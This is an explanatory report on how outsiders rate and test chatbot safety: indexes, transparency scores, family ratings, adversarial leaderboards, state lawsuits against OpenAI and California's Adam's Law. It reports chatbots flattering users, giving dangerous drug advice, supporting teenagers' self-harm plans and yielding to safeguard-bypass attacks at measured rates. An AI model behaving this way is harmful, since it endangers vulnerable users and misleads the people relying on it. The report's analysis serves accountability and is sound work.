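Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI auditors, and judging a procedure is different from measuring smoke. But the result is a good reason to ask who chose the auditor. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial ties to them, have a role in their governance or depend heavily on them for business.

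### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The index aims to counter competitive pressure by putting companies' reputations at stake. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside volunteer experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged them within each area, and averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

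| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

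A company's rank depends on how much weight each area gets. Only "current harms" deals directly with how products behave, and it counts for a sixth of the total. Meta came fourth overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat it in that area. Only four of the area's nine indicators are tests of models' answers, while others cover privacy, watermarks and military work.

The experts could also weight the indicators within an area as they liked. One might give a company a B because its chatbot did well in tests, and another might give it a D because of its military contracts. The average would be a C, which neither expert gave, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

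An average can also hide a model's serious weakness on one test. For its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) used five public safety tests, each with a best score of 1. On HarmBench, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok 4 only 0.40. Both did well on the other four tests, so Grok 4's average was still 0.84. Combining more tests may not help if they measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety tests on 192 models and found that three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context.

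The institute relies mostly on public documents and says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It therefore can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps quiet about good ones. Five companies also answered its survey, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

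Another of those indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organised that statement, so it is partly grading companies on support for its own campaign. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that several of the experts have long warned about advanced AI. Their grades could still be right, and the institute publishes its evidence so others can check it. But a panel less worried about extreme risks might have graded Mistral higher, since the company's leaders play those risks down.

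Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, because the firms that use them can add whatever controls they need. The objection is fair for indicators that assume a company controls how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework or why its models did badly in safety tests. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He cited the growing number of companies that answer it. That growth is evidence that companies care about their grades, but it doesn't show that they have made their chatbots safer.

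### Grading what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how open companies are. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its sources of training data. The average for 2025 was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's by 14.

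Part of the fall may come from changes in the method. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies in 2025, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, as it had done in 2024.

Companies that wrote their own reports for the Index scored considerably higher than those that didn't, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), perhaps because they knew where to find the information or because open companies were more willing to take part. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team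 says it had completed all scores before then, and a colleague reviewed his work.

A high score means that outsiders have more to check, not that a company's chatbot is safe, because a company can earn a point for disclosing a terrible result. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. This fits the economic argument about reputation, though the risk of embarrassment evidently didn't motivate xAI.

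Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, another Index researcher, also helped check whether companies had kept their promises to the White House. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, including to test their models before release and report what they found. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on public evidence that they had kept the commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

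For about half of what the researchers looked for, the public had no evidence that companies had kept their commitments, which were public promises meant to build trust. The scores don't mean that companies broke half of those promises, though. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about how, since details could help a thief.

### Ratings for families

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit known for its reviews of films and apps, rates chatbots by the risk they pose to young people. Its testers use teen accounts to chat about subjects such as self-harm, drugs and sex. This gives a closer picture of what families experience than a company's published policies do. By September 2025 it had rated Meta AI and Character.AI "unacceptable", Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "high" risk, ChatGPT "moderate" and Claude, which is meant only for adults, "minimal".

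Google disputed its rating, saying it had special protections for users under 18 and that the testers seemed to have referred to features those users couldn't access. It also acknowledged that some of Gemini's answers had not worked as intended and said it had added safeguards. Google couldn't fully check the criticism because it had not seen the testers' questions. Keeping questions private stops companies from training for them, but it makes the rating harder to challenge.

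A single label can also hide differences between uses. Claude had a "minimal" rating, but in November 2025 Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry lab advised teenagers not to use Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI for mental health support, because the chatbots missed warning signs that appeared gradually.

The organisation has also worked with OpenAI, a company it rates. They announced a partnership in 2024 to produce guidance for families, and in January 2026 they both backed a proposed California law on children's use of AI. There is no evidence that this improved ChatGPT's ratings, and the November warning suggests that the organisation was still willing to criticise ChatGPT. However, parents should be able to see such ties beside the ratings.

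### Attacking the safeguards directly

Some outsiders now test safeguards themselves instead of grading documents. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while an attacker could get such help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both received a C in that month's AI Safety Index, so a customer who compared only those grades would have missed a large difference between their models.

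Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 78 models and keeps the test questions private. In November 2026, attempts to get past safeguards on chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 69% chance with Neon.

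Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched on 1 December, that combines four public tests with a new one using common methods of attack. The index also covers harmless requests, so that over-refusal doesn't raise a model's score.

### Whether a better rating means less harm

None of these bodies appears to have shown that chatbots with better ratings cause less harm. Such evidence exists for cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States, compared its ratings with records of real accidents. Drivers of cars with the best rating in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst.

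Researchers can compare the death rates of car models because police record fatal crashes and governments record how many cars of each model are on the road. Nobody keeps comparable records for chatbots. News reports are a poor substitute because they reflect how many people use a product. Suppose one chatbot seriously harms one in a million of its 100 million users, and another harms ten in a million of its 5 million users. The first will have 100 victims and the second 50, though the second is ten times as dangerous to each user. The Future of Life Institute now grades companies on publicly reported incidents and on how the companies responded. The grades are useful for judging those responses, but not for estimating how risky a chatbot is.

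The institute also says its measures probably understate harm, because they leave out effects such as psychosis that are hard to count or trace to a product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies can see users' conversations, incident reports and the results of their internal tests, which makes many safety claims nearly impossible for outsiders to verify. They propose giving researchers structured access to this data, with some legal protection for companies that provide it, since the records could otherwise help people sue them. Researchers could then compare how often users of chatbots with different ratings received harmful answers, as long as they accounted for differences in who the users were and what they asked.

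## Safety claims in court and in law

A state attorney general can demand internal company records that parents and researchers can't see. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI, and New York's subpoenaed the company for documents on topics including user engagement, health data and its treatment of minors (The Next Web, 2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI.

### How the law tests a safety claim

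A consumer-protection claim depends on whether what a company told buyers, or left out, was false or likely to mislead a reasonable person, and whether it mattered to the buyers' decision. A state suing under Florida's law generally does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a buyer relied on a particular sentence.

Much depends on how specific the statement was. Courts tend to treat "we care about safety" as puffery, a boast too vague to be true or false, but a promise to alert parents whenever a child mentions suicide is specific enough to check. A true statement can also mislead. If a company says its chatbot refused every dangerous request in a test, but the test used only single questions and the chatbot often fails in long conversations, a parent could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is safe in long conversations too.

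States can also bring claims that don't depend on what the company said. Florida has combined several kinds of claim in its suit.

| Claim | What the state has to show | What it can leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment | That the chatbot physically injured anyone |
| Unfair practice | Consumers suffered substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh | That the company said anything false |
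| Defective design | The product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and this caused harm | That the company was careless |
| Failure to warn | The company gave inadequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about, and this caused harm | That the design was defective |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct harmed public health or rights that everyone shares | That any buyer was deceived |

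The last three claims come from older law on dangerous products and public harms. They apply even to a company that never advertised its chatbot as safe, but the first two require the state to show that the chatbot caused an injury, which is hard when a user was already ill or had other sources of bad advice. A deception claim avoids most of this difficulty, which helps explain why attorneys general rely on it so heavily.

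### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including every kind of claim in the table. According to *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (Mealey's, 2026), it opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website containing the words "built with safety in mind", to which Florida responds, "Not so." Everything in the right-hand column below is an allegation or evidence that Florida cites, and no court has ruled on it.

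| What OpenAI said | What Florida sets against it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", and safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch before Google, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time |
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version doesn't check ages, parents get alerts only if they link accounts, and researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use and self-injury |
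| ChatGPT can help people manage their health | In one study, people diagnosed themselves no better with AI than without it, and a Texas teenager died after ChatGPT told him that two drugs were safe to combine |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | In an international study, chatbots including ChatGPT made errors in about 45% of answers about the news |

The statement about teenagers looks like Florida's best target. It is fairly specific, OpenAI aimed it at parents, and a child's safety matters to them. "By default" also suggests that the protection works without a parent doing anything, but the alerts require linked accounts and even then cover only limited situations.

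Some of Florida's evidence is older than the product the statement describes. Florida cites the post as it appeared in June 2026, but the researchers who posed as teenagers ran their tests in 2025. Adam Raine, whose death Florida describes at length, died in April 2025 after using GPT-4o. According to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, many of the incidents in the complaint involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. To show that the statement was false when parents read it, Florida would do better to test the version teenagers were using at the time.

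Several of the studies also provide little evidence about ChatGPT in particular. Florida cites a psychiatrist's finding that, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month, but that figure covers several chatbots. A Drexel University study of teenagers' dependence used posts about companion chatbots. Such research shows that the danger is real and that a careful company would have known about it, but not how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers.

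The statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission is probably too vague to support a deception claim on its own. Florida tries to make it more concrete by citing OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI. According to the complaint, the team got 1% to 2%, much of it on old hardware. That would be a serious broken promise, but it concerned the risk of human extinction more than the answers a teenager gets, and few parents would have chosen ChatGPT because of it.

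Florida's health claim has a similar strength and weakness. In its complaint, Florida objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can reply that the chat window carries a notice saying so. A jury would have to decide whether a small notice corrects the impression left by an advertisement.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it built protection for minors into its products. In a statement quoted by California Insider, a spokesperson listed a more protective version for minors, a tool that predicts users' ages, a rule that gives users of uncertain age the protective version, and tools for parents. "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back," the spokesperson added, "but we're committed to getting this right."

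This partly answers the allegation that ChatGPT makes no effort to find out who is a child. But the system predicts age rather than verifying it, and has reportedly mistaken some minors for adults. Florida and OpenAI could therefore both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether "safe by default" was a fair description.

OpenAI has given a broader defence in three other suits, all over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which the accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT. It argues that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts agreed, claims of defective design would fail however dangerous the design was. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow is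 also contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

The service and free-speech arguments help OpenAI less against a claim of deception. A state can regulate misleading advertising for a service as well as for a product. The free-speech argument is about ChatGPT's output, but a deception claim is about OpenAI's own statements about ChatGPT, and the Constitution doesn't protect false commercial claims.

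The parties spent the first months arguing over which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, saying it raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). One of Florida's counts relies on the federal children's privacy law, but only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. In September a federal judge decided that this wasn't enough to keep the case in federal court and returned it to state court, as *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

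Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the attorney general wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. This goes well beyond the usual remedy for a misleading statement, which is an order to stop making it. Florida needs its claims of unfairness, dangerous design or nuisance to justify such a broad order. Rinkerman (2026) reports that the attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

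### The suits by eight other states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI at the Iowa Capitol. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana also sued. Iowa alleges that OpenAI failed to properly warn about ChatGPT or restrict its use, especially by minors, even though the chatbot had given false medical advice and encouraged violence and self-harm. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites suits by bereaved parents.

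The states suing OpenAI could have sued together but filed separately. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, told reporters that separate suits let each state use its own consumer-fraud law, and Nebraska's, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Carolino (2026) explains in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* that Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, while Nebraska also uses a law on the design of online services for children. Courts in different states may therefore rule differently on the same sentence on OpenAI's website.

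Some of the attorneys general have made claims that their evidence is unlikely to support. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said that ChatGPT has no age verification and no guardrails for conversations about suicide, school shootings or self-harm. The claim about age verification may be literally true. The claim about guardrails conflicts with test results, including those that clinicians produced for OpenAI, which show that ChatGPT has safeguards but that they sometimes fail. A state has a better chance of proving that the safeguards are less reliable than OpenAI implied.

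*Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the suits also cover the recent behaviour of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. California's suit of November 2026 also concerns statements about how agents were tested and contained, not a chatbot's answers.

### Rulings and settlements so far

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company misled the public about the safety of its companion chatbots while they exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. Because Character.AI's business is companion chatbots, Kentucky, unlike Florida, doesn't have to link research on companions to a general-purpose assistant.

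No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company's statements about safety were deceptive. The closest rulings decided whether a case could continue. In those rulings, the judge assumed the allegations were true and considered only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

Two of these rulings come from Iowa and applied the same Consumer Fraud Act that the state is now using against OpenAI. In 2024, the court let a suit over TikTok's statements about its app go ahead but refused a temporary injunction (*Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Iowa District Court for Polk County, 2024). In May 2026, it let Iowa pursue claims that the games company Roblox had misled parents about the number and quality of its safety tools, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (2026). What OpenAI told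 parents is very similar to a promise about safety tools, so Iowa's suit against it has a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.

The most important early ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, such as a failure to check ages, but not for claims about the ideas a chatbot expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury tested either point.

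If other courts make the same distinction between a chatbot's design and its words, how a company makes a chatbot safe could affect its liability. A missing age check or a failure to interrupt a conversation about suicide seems to fall under design. A tendency to flatter users is harder to classify, because it comes from training but appears only in the chatbot's words.

Settlements can still be expensive. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states sued after Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety. Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. A misleading advertisement might count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000, but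 if the court counted one for each of 100,000 Floridians who saw it, the maximum would be $1 billion.

### What Adam's Law requires

Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, but California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) adds duties that apply earlier. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026.

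California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, defined them as systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excluded bots used only for customer service. Under a definition like this, a general assistant may count as a companion because of how it behaves, even if its maker doesn't sell it as one.

From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. According to CalMatters' digest of the June version of the bill, the written assessment must cover the chatbot's design and operation and summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm listed in the law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a September summary, describes the assessment as annual. An annual assessment could easily have missed the flattering GPT-4o update of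 April 2025, which an assessment before each substantial change might have caught.

Independent auditors then check whether the operator has complied. They report their findings to California's attorney general, but the reports are confidential, so parents won't be able to compare the audits of different chatbots. The attorney general also oversees a system for reporting incidents.

Families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default protections and harmful output. The Senate's list of these rules doesn't include the risk assessment or the audit, which suggests that only the state can act if a company neglects them. SB 243 already let people injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation.

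Adam's Law improves on the paid certificates that companies can already get, because an auditor has to check compliance with duties the legislature wrote, not just with the company's own procedures. But a law can require an evaluation without setting a pass mark. If an operator tests for emotional dependence and its chatbot does badly, the legal consequences will depend largely on whether the other rules, such as the ban on certain harmful outputs, cover that result.

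States have also begun to prepare for outside scrutiny of the most capable AI models, though mainly because of catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act sets up a state office to oversee such developers. Parents wouldn't learn much from either law about how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager.

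### Company lobbying and the objections to new duties

Companies have tried to shape these laws. NPR reported in September 2026 that Google had played a part in drafting chatbot bills. This isn't improper in itself, since legislators often need engineers to tell them which duties a chatbot can meet. But a company can use a draft to make its existing safeguards the legal standard, which would cost it nothing and might burden its rivals.

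In California, a coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of SB 1119 as too prescriptive and burdensome. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, the trade group TechNet pointed to the bill's overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

The startups' objection is plausible because an audit costs about the same regardless of how many people use the product. If an audit costs $200,000, a company with 10 million users pays two cents per user, while a company with 10,000 users pays $20. Exempting small companies would solve this but leave their users with less protection. A simpler audit for small operators would be a better compromise.

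The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, has made a more general case against such rules. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), Daniel Castro argues that governments should enforce existing laws, regulate how AI systems perform rather than how they are built, and make sure that a rule's benefits exceed its costs.

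Castro is right that existing law can do a lot. The suits by Florida and the eight other states rely mostly on consumer-protection laws that are much older than ChatGPT. But such suits are slow, and they work best against a company that made a specific promise. They do little about a company that says nothing about safety, or about a harm that no family has traced to a chatbot.

His point about performance is also good, because a company can fill in a risk assessment carefully and still release a dangerous chatbot. But a performance rule needs a reliable measure, and nobody has one for delusions that develop over months. For harms like these, the best a law can do for now may be to make companies look for problems and show the results to someone outside the company.

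New duties could also make chatbots worse for some users. A company that fears being sued over one bad answer may refuse to discuss suicide at all, or ban teenagers, as Florida wants. Some of those teenagers would be better off, but others would lose help with homework or move to a less careful service. OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT may be an alternative to a ban, but nobody has yet measured whether it protects teenagers better.

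### How liability changes the incentive to invest

Liability for harm gives a company a direct reason to prevent it, and in Tsoy's model this increases investment when safety data can prevent most of the accidents. Liability for statements has a weaker effect. Suppose a company expects to pay $50 million in penalties for advertising its chatbot as safe for teenagers. It could avoid them by spending $30 million on training and testing to make the statement true, or by deleting the advertisement, which is cheaper if it loses only $5 million in sales. Parents would benefit from no longer being misled, but the chatbot would be just as dangerous. Claims for failure to warn make it harder to avoid liability by staying silent, though a company can often defend against them by giving a warning that few people read.

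Penalties for false statements can also discourage companies from making honest ones. The Florida Attorney General argues that OpenAI knew of the danger, quoting the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, where it admitted that the model might give advice on committing crimes, and its 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive. Using these documents is fair, since a company that knows of a danger should act on it. But other companies' lawyers may respond by advising them to test less or to publish less of what they find.

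A duty to test removes the first of these options, because a company can't avoid liability by choosing not to know. Audits under Adam's Law are also confidential, which should make it less risky for companies to be frank with the auditor than with the public. In return, California has accepted that parents choosing between chatbots may not learn which ones did badly, although the attorney general will.
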